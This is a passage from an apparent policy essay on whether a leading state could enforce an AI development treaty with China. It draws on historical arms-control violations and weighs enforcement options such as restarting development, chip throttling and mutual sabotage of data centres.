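The follower's expectations explain these results better than the size of the lead does. In 1921 Japan's leaders expected to fall further behind if they didn't sign. In 1946 Stalin expected to have a bomb within a few years, and in 1970 the Soviet government had good reason to think it could master MIRVs. A follower that expects to catch up can do better by holding out, as Fearon described.

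What the leader did with its lead also mattered. Hughes gave up the American lead at the start, and other governments could watch the ships being scrapped. Baruch's plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage, after the Soviets had opened their country to inspection. The American MIRV proposal would have made the American lead permanent.

In both nuclear cases, agreement came after the gap had closed. The United States and the Soviet Union first signed limits on long-range missiles in 1972, once the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. They agreed on an outline limit for missiles with MIRVs at Vladivostok in November 1974, little more than a year after the first Soviet tests. Both dates support the case for near parity, but they don't show that parity caused the agreements, because relations had also improved and satellites had made verification much easier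 than in 1946.

The naval treaty had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Nobody could hide a battleship, Britain had no wish to fight the United States, and Japan received a valuable promise about Pacific bases. Still, the American lead in compute is roughly comparable to Hughes's position, because chips, like shipyards, determine how fast a country could advance if the talks failed. That lead would help persuade China to sign only if Chinese leaders expected it to last. If Chris McGuire is right that they still think they can catch up, an American president who offered them a treaty today would be closer to Truman's position than to Hughes's.

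## Whether stronger states punished treaty violations

Getting a weaker rival to sign an agreement achieves little if the rival can then break it safely. In January 1961, while governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, the strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. The debate was mostly about how to detect secret tests, and Iklé thought it neglected the harder problem of how to respond to a violation. A government that expects to get caught will still cheat if it thinks it can talk the injured country out of reacting, or withstand the reaction.

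In 1961, Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked what follows the detection of an arms-control violation. He meant the question literally, though *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) notes that people who remember Iklé's title usually take it as rhetorical. His RAND study from the year before, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), listed four possible consequences of a detected violation: world opinion might turn against the violator, or the injured country might retaliate politically, rebuild the forces it would have had without the agreement, or go further and leave the violator worse off than if there had been no agreement.

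Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones, and that injured countries would find it hard to keep sanctions up. He also thought that restoring the old military balance was a weak deterrent, because a violator would be ahead if it got away with cheating and only back where it started if it didn't.

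Abraham and colleagues' payoff table shows when that reasoning works. With the original values (7.4 for cheating successfully, 6 for complying and 5 for a race), cheating is the better choice if the chance of getting away with it is above 42%. If the violator never valued the treaty and gets 5 from either complying or racing, cheating is better at any chance above zero. A punishment that left a caught cheat with 2 instead of 5 would raise the threshold for this violator from zero to 56%.

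Punishing a violation also burdens the country that does it. Iklé wrote that a country that wants to deter violations must be ready for a "double sacrifice", meaning higher military spending and the risk of a faster arms race. A lead should make both easier to bear. Four well-known violations give some evidence on whether stronger countries have in fact been more willing to punish.

Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) examine three of the four in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, asking the same twelve questions about each. They wrote it for the National Institute for Public Policy, the think tank where Michaela Dodge works, with funding from a Pentagon agency. They are sceptical of arms control in general, which matters more for their recommendations than for their account of events.

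### Germany after Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, heavy artillery, military aircraft and submarines. Britain and France still had huge stocks of weapons from the war. Allied inspectors could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked.

The German army began evading the Treaty of Versailles at once. It reopened its banned general staff as the "Troops Office". Designers from the arms company Krupp, working under a false name, developed a family of tanks and called them tractors. Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret base in the Soviet Union. The German officers who were supposed to help the inspectors nearly always gave advance warning of surprise visits.

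At first the Allies enforced the Treaty of Versailles. In the summer of 1920 they threatened to occupy German territory unless the army shrank, and Germany quickly met most of their demands. A similar ultimatum worked in 1921. Koch and colleagues find that nothing short of threatened occupation had much effect in the 1920s.

The Allies stopped making such threats while they were still far stronger than Germany. Many British officials had come to think the treaty too harsh, and they worried more about communism and French dominance than about the German army. France occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, and afterwards felt it couldn't act without Britain. In December 1924 the inspectors reported a long list of continuing violations. Ten months later Britain, France and Germany agreed on the Locarno Pact, which was supposed to begin a new era of good relations, and Allied leaders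 no longer wanted to discuss the violations.

Allied inspectors left Germany on 31 January 1927, according to the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*. Marshal Ferdinand Foch announced that Germany had fully complied. Time's *Momentous Transition* commented, "Marshal Foch of all men best knows it is not true," but still approved, arguing that Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe and that there was no need to insist on every detail.

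In 1927 the Allies were still militarily ahead of Germany, and no single German violation of the Treaty of Versailles had changed the balance much. The Allies tolerated small violations that didn't affect who was ahead, as supporters of a long lead in AI recommend. But together those violations gave Germany trained pilots, tested tank designs and a core of professional officers, all of which Hitler later used.

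After 1927 the League of Nations was responsible for checking compliance, but it had no troops and no inspectors in Germany, and it did nothing. Hitler took power in 1933 and expanded the secret programmes. Krupp was to deliver 750 tanks by March 1935. That month Hitler renounced the treaty limits and announced an army of 500,000. Britain, France and Italy protested. In June Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a fleet of up to 35% of British tonnage, including submarines.

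In March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, the border region that the treaty had demilitarised. France seemed ready to respond, but only with Britain, and Britain suggested leaving the matter to the League. According to Koch and colleagues, historians agree that a French or British attack would have succeeded quickly, probably because the Germans would have withdrawn. French leaders didn't know this and greatly overestimated the German army. Hitler, who had concealed the extent of his rearmament until 1935, now encouraged their mistake by concealing how few weapons he had.

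Dodge and Hochberg complain that other governments knowingly let Germany cheat. That is true of the years after 1925, but the Allies' threats in 1920 and 1921 worked. The Allies had about as large an advantage in 1927 as they had in those years, but they were less willing to use it.

### A radar in the wrong place

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. It banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles, because each side's security depended on being able to strike back. The negotiators paid special attention to the large radars needed to guide such a defence. A country could build interceptors in secret, but a large radar took five to seven years to build and was visible to satellites. So the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. If one side started building a forbidden radar, the other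 would have years to respond before it was finished.

American negotiators thought a violation of this rule was unlikely because the other side would almost certainly see it. They didn't plan how to respond to one, apparently for the same reason.

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 km from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. One of its two buildings eventually stood 270 feet high. Analysts estimated that work began in 1981 or 1982, though the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* describes several years of construction before the discovery. Even a structure this large can go unnoticed for a year or more if nobody has a reason to look there.

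The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. This was a poor excuse because the radar pointed at the horizon instead of the sky. American officials raised the matter within months, in the commission that the two countries had set up for such disputes. The commission made no progress. A US defence secretary, quoted by Roberts, called the commission "a diplomatic carpet" for Soviet violations.

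The United States also did not punish the Soviet Union specifically for the radar. President Reagan stopped observing the limits of an unratified arms treaty in 1986, but he cited Soviet violations in general. In March 1987 he declared that compliance with earlier agreements was an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, but that December he signed a new agreement with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles.

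He was more consistent about the radar itself, insisting that it be dismantled. The Soviets tried to get around this by offering to stop building it if the United States stopped modernising its own radars in Greenland and Britain. In July 1988 they offered to dismantle it if Washington promised to observe the 1972 treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. They also proposed turning the site into an international space centre. A memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, published by the U.S. State Department, includes options for letting them reuse the site or adding a friendly statement about the treaty, but every option begins with dismantling the radar.

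That August the two countries held a formal review of the treaty. In its statement, the United States called the radar a "significant violation of a central element" of the treaty (reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, FAS 1988). It now said that further nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

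In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to dismantle the radar station without conditions. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament the next month that the station was an open violation (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Workers began taking it apart in the spring of 1990 (Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

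The United States couldn't have bombed the radar without risking nuclear war, but it could withhold something Gorbachev wanted. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2019), he needed a treaty reducing long-range nuclear forces, and the radar was an obstacle to it. Shevardnadze gave much the same explanation, and mentioned complaints, apparently from the military, that Soviet interests were being forgotten (Los Angeles Times 1989). The evidence was also strong enough that there was little argument in Washington. Gerard Smith, the former SALT negotiator, and other prominent supporters of arms control publicly criticised the Kremlin.

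The radar may also have been easy to give up. Former Soviet officials say that the military first chose a legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, but building on permafrost there would have been difficult and expensive. By their account, the Soviet side knew that Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty but expected the Americans to treat the violation as a technicality. Some Pentagon officials never believed this explanation and thought the site suited a nationwide defence. If the former officials are right, the case shows that patient pressure can end a violation committed for convenience, but it doesn't show that pressure can stop a government determined to gain an advantage.

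The two countries were near equals only in nuclear weapons. The Soviet economy was in trouble and Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending, so he needed an agreement more than Reagan or Bush did. In Iklé's terms, he lost almost nothing by getting caught. The Soviet Union lost the money it had spent on the radar and went back to complying. In 1992, the United States agreed in principle to let Russia turn the remains into a furniture factory.

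### Iraq's missing weapons

The gap in power was largest in the case of Iraq. In 1991, an American-led coalition expelled the Iraqi army from Kuwait in a four-day ground campaign. The UN Security Council then ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and any missile with a range above 150 km. Inspectors had the right to enter any site without notice, and economic sanctions would stay in place until Iraq disarmed.

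Saddam Hussein's government filed false declarations and kept inspectors out of buildings. It also secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons soon after the war. In 1995 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected and revealed how large the nuclear programme had been. Iraq then appeared to comply with most of its nuclear obligations, but inspectors still couldn't account for large quantities of chemical and biological material.

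Support for enforcement weakened over time. Koch and colleagues say that of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United States and Britain kept demanding full compliance. Several of the others wanted to trade with Iraq again. Roberts adds that a country has little reason to join in enforcement when the violation doesn't threaten it. East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq, and Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea.

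In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days because it had obstructed inspections. The inspectors left just before the bombing and didn't return for almost four years. Koch and colleagues judge the operation counterproductive.

In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq. They found that virtually all the banned weapons were gone, most of them for more than a decade. An American investigation concluded in 2004 that Saddam had planned to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, mainly to restore Iraq's power against Iran. It is still uncertain why he let the world believe he had banned weapons. The war killed nearly 4,500 American soldiers and, by conservative counts, more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

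Iraq had broken two obligations. It had kept prohibited weapons, a violation that had mostly ended by the time of the invasion, and it was still refusing to account for them. The United States had good evidence of the refusal and took it as evidence that Iraq still had the weapons. Many careful people did the same. In the spring of 2001, Roberts wrote that Iraq's illicit programmes posed a "real and substantial military threat" to its neighbours. The inspectors who returned in November 2002 found no arsenal, but they couldn't prove that there was none because Iraq had destroyed its weapons without witnesses.

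Hitler in 1936 and Saddam in 2002 both hoped to benefit from looking more dangerous than they were. Hitler's bluff kept France from acting because France feared losing a war. The United States did not fear losing to Iraq, so Saddam's bluff helped bring about the invasion that overthrew him.

### Iran's one-year margin

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China comes closest to the reasoning behind a lead in AI, because its negotiators wanted a set amount of time to respond to a violation. They wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, instead of the two or three months it would have needed before the deal. During that year, the other governments were supposed to notice the violation, agree on what was happening and stop it.

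Iran was allowed to run 5,060 of its oldest type of centrifuge and keep 300 kg of uranium compound at a low level of enrichment. A rough calculation shows where the one-year figure came from. Enrichment effort is measured in separative work units, and one bomb takes about 5,400 of them, starting from natural uranium. About 900 units had already gone into the permitted stockpile, leaving 4,500. Each centrifuge did about 0.9 units a year, or about 4,550 for all of them, so Iran would have needed almost exactly a year.

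In June 2018, Koch and colleagues listed a possible Iranian violation of the nuclear deal among the main problems of the day. The United States had left the deal a month earlier. International inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits, but President Trump argued that the deal was too weak because its central restrictions would expire and it didn't cover missiles. He restored American sanctions before Iran broke those limits.

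Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then openly exceeded them from July 2019. Inspectors confirmed the first breaches within days. In 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, which takes well over nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade. By 2022 American officials thought it could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks. Building a usable weapon would have taken longer, probably months at least.

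When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The day before, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had declared that Iran was breaking its separate obligations to inspectors. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June. According to an early American intelligence assessment, Iran's programme was delayed by a few months. The Pentagon later said the delay was up to two years.

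Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the deal to bring back UN sanctions, which Russia and China refused to recognise. At the end of 2025 inspectors still couldn't say where all the highly enriched uranium was.

The one-year margin was meant to give the other parties time to respond if Iran broke a working agreement, but it was never tested that way because the United States, the strongest party, left first. The margin came from limits on centrifuges and uranium, and once Iran stopped observing them, it shrank from a year to a few weeks in under three years. The United States remained vastly stronger throughout, and its military superiority made the bombing possible but didn't preserve the margin.

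One difference is that a lead in AI would exist before a treaty and wouldn't depend on one. But the leader could also leave the treaty while the follower was complying, and the follower would then have no reason to stay within the treaty's limits.

### Comparing the four

| | Germany, 1920–36 | Soviet radar, 1983–89 | Iraq, 1991–2003 | Iran, 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who was stronger** | Britain and France, by a wide margin at first | Neither in nuclear weapons, the United States economically | The United States, overwhelmingly | The United States, overwhelmingly |
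| **From violation to detection** | Often a few years, and no time at all in 1935 and 1936 | One or two years, perhaps more | Up to four years for parts of the programmes | Days |
| **From detection to response** | Months in 1920–21, never after 1927 | Months to the first complaint | Sanctions already in force, bombing in 1998, invasion in 2003 | Sanctions already in force, bombing after six years |
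| **Main response** | Threats of occupation, then protests and concessions | Diplomatic pressure and delay of a new treaty | Inspections, sanctions and war | Sanctions and air strikes |
| **Result** | Partial compliance, then open rearmament | Radar dismantled | Weapons destroyed, but a war fought over them anyway | Sites damaged, uranium unaccounted for at the end of 2025 |

The middle of the table doesn't fit the idea that strength decides the outcome. Only one violation ended cleanly, and in that case the injured country couldn't use force. But these four cases can't establish that equal strength works better.

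Every case that Koch and colleagues studied involves a violation or a collapse. If the threat of punishment stopped nine out of ten would-be violators, a study of violations would include only the tenth, and threats would look useless. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their cases are skewed in this way, but add that arms control agreements nobody has violated are rare.

The result also depends on which cases are chosen. The fourth case in the study is North Korea, which signed a deal with the United States in 1994 and secretly began enriching uranium. The United States was far stronger in this case too, but it moved from threats to concessions, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Replacing Iraq with North Korea would make strength look even less useful. Including the Washington Naval Treaty, which Japan left legally after giving notice, would add a case with no violation to punish.

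The most serious difficulty is that a much stronger country can impose a treaty instead of negotiating one. Britain, France and their allies wrote the Treaty of Versailles without Germany, and the Security Council imposed disarmament on Iraq after a war. The Soviet Union accepted the 1972 treaty willingly. Koch and colleagues find that governments are more likely to violate agreements they were forced to accept. The violators had the most reason to resent the terms in the cases with the largest gaps in power, so it's impossible to tell how much of the cheating was due to resentment and how much to the gap in power. A country far enough ahead in AI to dictate a treaty might also have a partner that resents the terms and is more likely to violate them.

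### Will and information

Changes within a single case are better evidence than comparisons between cases, because more conditions stay the same. Germany is the clearest example. Between 1921 and 1927, the treaty, the parties and the balance of power barely changed, but the Allies went from issuing ultimatums to withdrawing inspectors. This suggests that the Allies needed their strength to make the early threats, but that strength alone was not enough to lead them to make later ones.

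Koch and colleagues think unequal stakes may be the most important influence on whether violators comply. Germany wanted to be a great power again more than Britain wanted to count German tanks. The radar mattered less to Gorbachev than better relations with the West. A lead changes what a country can do about a violation, but it doesn't necessarily make the country care more about it. The country may even care less, as in 1927, because being far ahead makes it feel safe.

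Governments were also slow. The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar six years after the United States had found it. The United States bombed Iran six years after the first open breaches, and invaded Iraq twelve years after ordering it to disarm. If the leading state in AI has about a year to respond, all of these responses would have been too late. However, these governments often had years to spare, which may be why they were slow. In 1920 the Allies threatened occupation about six months after the treaty came into force, so a quick response is possible when governments want one.

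The quality of the information also mattered. At Krasnoyarsk, the rule concerned a radar's location and the direction it faced, and one photograph could show both. The Americans argued for years about what the radar was for, but they didn't need to know that to call it a violation. In Iraq, the question was whether the country still had banned weapons, and no inspection could quickly prove that it didn't. The United States had more power and more determination in Iraq than in any of the other cases, and it went to war over weapons that Iraq no longer had.

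Using force also tended to cut off the information needed for enforcement. After France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923, Germany shut out their inspectors for most of the year. After the bombing of Iraq in 1998, there were no inspections for almost four years, and Americans grew more certain of their beliefs about Iraq's weapons. After the strikes on Iran in June 2025, inspectors lost track of its most highly enriched uranium. A stronger country can usually destroy the sites it knows about, but it may then know much less about what remains.

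## Whether the leader could and would punish a violation in AI

If China broke an AI treaty, the United States could resume its own development, cut off chips and other trade, or sabotage the data centres involved. These responses work at very different speeds, and they don't all depend on being ahead in AI.

### Resuming development

A threat to resume development deters China only if China believes it. In Gan's model, a leader that finds a violation carries out the threat only if the strategic value it recovers by racing exceeds the added cost and risk.

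In Gan's main example, a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. Strategic control is worth 4, and the leader can expect half of it, so racing recovers 60% of 2, or 1.2. The leader also loses 0.6 more by racing than by pausing, and another 0.2 because racing raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% (with only the follower advancing) to 40%, and survival is worth 1. The gain of 1.2 exceeds the total loss of 0.8, so the leader restarts.

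The same formula gives a different answer if a race is more dangerous:

| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Value recovered by restarting | Added cost and risk | Does the leader restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.9 | Yes, barely |
| 60% | 0.8 | 1.0 | No |
| 80% | 0.4 | 1.2 | No |

The threat fails at about 53%, so a government that signs a treaty because it thinks an AI race would probably kill everyone can't easily threaten to start one. President Trump, who doesn't want to slow down at all, could make the threat more convincingly than a president who had spent a year warning about extinction.

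The table is based on the assumption that the follower's project is much less dangerous on its own than a race would be. If the follower's project alone were nearly as risky as a race, the leader would add little danger by racing too, and the threat would work up to a risk of about 70%.

In Gan's harder case, which uses the AI Futures Project's risks, the treaty can't hold at first. A race that begins on the first day of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the leader wouldn't restart the race to punish a violation, and inspections can't deter the follower, however good they are. After 6.1 months, safety research during the pause has reduced the danger enough for the leader to do so. The treaty would need some other punishment until then.

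A lead makes restarting somewhat more attractive. At the original risks, a leader that expects 60% of control recovers 1.44, compared with 1.2 for a country that expects half. But a country doesn't need a lead to make the threat credible. By Gan's formula, a one-third share is enough, so two equals could both make the threat. A follower that expects a 20% share could not, because it would recover only 0.48 and lose 0.8.

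### A slower restart

Gan's treaty game offers the leader only a race or more waiting. A real government could restart at a moderate speed, which might be less dangerous. Gan estimates the danger of several speeds for a world without a treaty, where the follower races from the start:

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races, with 50% of its compute on research and 5% on safety | 80% |
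| Spends 2.5% on research and 5% on safety | 57% |
| Spends 5% on research and 25% on safety | 41% |
| Slows down whenever the estimated danger reaches a ceiling | 97% |

The leader finishes first in the second and third rows, despite doing so little research, because the follower depends heavily on copying. The ceiling is worse than a race because it slows the leader late in development, when models are most dangerous, and the follower can then catch up without taking the same care.

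These figures assume that the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other's AI, which may be wrong. They still suggest that the United States could threaten a response about half as dangerous as a full race and expect to stay ahead. China should find that threat easier to believe than the threat of a full race.

Restarting also gives the violator new work to copy. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, give the example of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. A leader that restarted to punish a violation would do better to keep its new models inside its laboratories.

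Gan's game also ends after one violation and one response. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper on technology races, criticises earlier models with fixed endpoints because they can't show whether a threat of mutual defection would sustain cooperation over time. Washington might restart development for two months to bring Beijing back to negotiations. That would be less dangerous than racing to the end, but Beijing would have to believe that Washington would stop again.

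### Throttling as a threat and a reward

Cutting off trade doesn't require the leader to build anything dangerous. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. The obvious target is China's access to computing power.

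Abraham and colleagues' payoff table shows how this might change China's decision. A follower that thinks it has a 40% chance of winning values a race at 4.2, so it turns down a treaty worth 3.6. If throttling would reduce its chance to 30%, the race is worth only 3.4, so it should sign. The same threat could then deter it from violating the treaty, since a follower caught cheating would end up in a throttled race.

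Throttling could also matter if the leader is too frightened to restart. In Gan's main example, a successful breakout is worth 0.7 more than complying. Suppose the leader never restarts and inspectors have an even chance of catching a violation. To deter a violation, a trade penalty would then have to reduce the violator's payoff by at least 1.4, almost as much as the 1.5 each country gains from having the treaty instead of a race. Ordinary sanctions on a few companies would probably fall well short of that.

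China also has to believe that the throttling would stop if it complied, and a president may be unable to promise this. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that a House committee advanced in January. The bill would give Congress 30 days to review and potentially block any licence to export advanced AI chips to a foreign adversary. It would also require officials to refuse licences for chips more powerful than Nvidia's H200. Under such a law, the president could threaten China with fewer chips but couldn't offer it the best ones as a reward. GZERO Media expects Congress to add further export controls to the annual defence bill (*The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*).

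### How quickly a cut-off would work

A ban on new chips does not affect the chips a hidden project already has. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity from the first day of the breakout lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. The United States would gain less time if it cut off chips only after inspectors had found the project.

The United States could withdraw rented computing power sooner, because the chips are in other people's data centres. Even this might not gain much time. Under the square-root rule, China would have to lose 44% of its research compute to slow its own research by a quarter. In Gan's model, that slowdown adds only 1.5 months to the catch-up time. China could also move chips from commercial laboratories to the hidden project, so that most of the loss fell on chatbot companies.

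*The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, cites a Reuters report that renewed controls on chips and distillation visibly slowed Chinese progress within weeks. This supports the case for throttling, but it concerns companies that were trying to release products. A government planning a breakout could stockpile chips first.

The column also points out a drawback of closing the offshore data centres to Chinese customers. The centres may have given the United States a way to see what Chinese developers were doing, and American intelligence may find that harder once those developers move their work to China.

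The US can cut off access to American models even faster than access to chips. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to shut off access to Anthropic's latest models, then restored it 18 days later, according to Lawfare. Cutting off access would be a useful first response to a violation because it takes effect at once and is easy to reverse. It wouldn't stop a project that had already copied what it needed, or one that ran on Chinese models.

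### China's growing supply of its own chips

Whether throttling remains a serious threat depends on how many chips China can make. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares two American policies. In one, Washington lets Chinese firms rent computing power through large American cloud companies. In the other, it restricts remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws permission to sell H200s. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use:

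| Chinese chip production | If Washington makes deals | If Washington enforces strict controls |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

By the square-root rule, strict controls would make Chinese research 46% slower than under the deal-making policy in the first row, but only 23% slower in the second, where China's chip industry does well. These gaps would take years to develop, so they are more useful for judging how China might weigh a long treaty than how fast Washington could stop a breakout.

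China still depends heavily on foreign AI chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites a report that Huawei would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. Beijing is trying to reduce this dependence. It has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to a Reuters report carried by Investor.bg. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million Nvidia H200 chips for 2026, but Esposito and Sergi cite reports that Beijing would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances.

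Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to argue that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. GZERO Media objects that China is already dependent and is investing heavily in its own chips anyway. If that is right, the threat to cut off chip sales will weaken whether the US sells freely or restricts sales now, though strict controls may give Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei.

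Washington also needs other governments to cooperate. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws lessons from CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, and predicts that similar conflicts between partners will recur. An American lead in models doesn't resolve those conflicts. According to the report NDTV carried, enforcing limits on remote access could mean monitoring data centres in Japan and several Southeast Asian countries, many of which Trump alienated with his 2025 trade war.

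### What China could withhold

*Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) describes how China responded to American chip controls by limiting its own exports of critical minerals, most importantly rare earths. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, and a Lawfare essay says the United States has no quick answer to that.

Analysts told Reuters that American car-part supply chains ran short within weeks of China restricting rare earths in 2025. Investor.bg reported their view that this helped bring Trump to talks in Busan, South Korea, that October. China has since prepared other ways to retaliate. In April 2026 it gave officials powers to expel people, seize assets and investigate foreign firms they accuse of discriminating against Chinese supply chains.

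Punishment is harder when it could hurt the leader sooner than the violator. If Washington cut off chips after a violation, American factories might run short of parts within weeks, while the hidden project could continue for months on the chips it already had. A president would face angry manufacturers well before seeing any benefit.

A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod Rare Earth Export Controls* argues instead that the United States has "escalation dominance", meaning that it can win by raising the stakes further than China can. For instance, the speaker thinks a Chinese threat to turn away the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's products would be empty, because China would suffer more than TSMC. The United States may have that advantage in a long trade war, but enforcing a treaty requires winning before the violator catches up, and China's best weapon, restricting rare earth exports, works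 quickly. A large American stockpile of rare earths, bought before the treaty was signed, would probably help enforcement more than another month's lead in AI models.

### What Washington has done so far

Recent American behaviour gives some evidence that Washington is reluctant to use trade as a punishment. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Trump administration held back from new export controls or sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the trade truce. By September 2026 the administration had also avoided harsher measures against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia and declined to blacklist companies that had systematically distilled American models. The report carried by NDTV adds that Xi used rare earths to block a proposed rule that would have put many more Chinese companies under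 American sanctions.

American companies can slow enforcement too. They have a lot to lose, since Huang had estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm, was suspected of supplying Chinese customers with American compute. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of the firm after Nvidia's general counsel contacted officials. For months, the department also held off on blacklisting Megaspeed, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act.

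Washington finally blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November, after the affair had become a public scandal. A week earlier it had tightened its rules on remote access to chips. So it can act against China's interests, even during a truce. But GZERO Media thinks officials designed the new remote-access rule to avoid antagonising China too much, and Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to keep American policy somewhere between its two scenarios.

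None of these cases involved a treaty violation. A secret attempt to build superintelligence would frighten Washington much more than smuggled chips do, and a treaty could commit it to a response in advance. Still, the United States worried about rare earths even though it was ahead in AI throughout this period.

### Sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a faster way to stop a rival's project, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no country would try to build superintelligence, because each would expect its rivals to wreck the project. Rivals might begin with covert sabotage, such as interfering with a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.

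Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. They say states already have the means and motive to threaten each other's projects, and they want to turn this into stable deterrence.

MAIM is meant to work without a treaty, but it could help enforce one. A treaty could specify which projects are forbidden, and inspectors could supply evidence that a country had started one. Without an agreed limit, each government has to guess how much progress its rivals will tolerate.

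A government that had prepared a cyberattack might carry it out within hours, whereas a paused laboratory could take months to return to full speed. Sabotage also delays the violator directly, so the leader doesn't have to race. It could therefore substitute for restarting AI development in Gan's harder case, where the leader is too afraid of a race to join one.

To sabotage a project that violates the agreement, a government has to find the right building or network, whereas it can restart its own laboratories once it is confident that a violation has occurred somewhere in China. A violator would probably hide its chips in several small sites, so destroying one might leave the others running.

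Covert sabotage may also fail to deter a violator that doesn't recognize it as sabotage. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so the violator might blame a bug, fix it and continue. The attacker could reveal what it had done, but would then give up the secrecy that made the sabotage less likely to provoke a war.

### Critics of mutual sabotage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see real advantages in MAIM. Mutual deterrence would slow both countries instead of speeding them up, as a race does. But they doubt it would last, because better surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible and large projects with state support might become very hard to hack. A rival could then threaten these projects only with missiles, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable.

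Katzke and Futerman oppose such attacks altogether. Arbel and Tokson share their fear that a country might attack first if its rival seemed close to building a superweapon, and add that the attack might be nuclear. Sabotage is supposed to make a first strike unnecessary by giving the frightened country a smaller attack to use, but this only works if the victim doesn't retaliate with a larger one.

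Arbel and Tokson also doubt that advanced AI could disable China's nuclear forces, since many of the systems involved aren't networked and would be hard to disrupt with cyberattacks. This weakens the case for sabotage. Chinese leaders who expect their deterrent to survive have less reason to attack an American AI project, and American leaders who expect the same should be very cautious about bombing a data centre in China.

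### A punishment the follower can use

China could threaten to sabotage an American data centre whether its models were six months or two years behind, as long as it could still get into the network or hit the building. Sabotage therefore gives the follower a way to punish a leader that breaks the treaty, which it can't do by restarting AI development from far behind. Plan A's kill switches serve the same purpose with both governments' consent.

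China has far less compute than the United States, so it would do badly in an exchange of random attacks. But to stop a breakout, it would need to disrupt only the few sites where American companies were training their most advanced models.

If both countries can stop each other's projects like this, a treaty doesn't need a leader to enforce it. A long American lead might make the arrangement less stable. American models are already much better than Chinese ones at hacking tasks, and the United States could use them to protect its own data centres. China would then lose its less violent ways of stopping American projects first, and might attack before it lost them.
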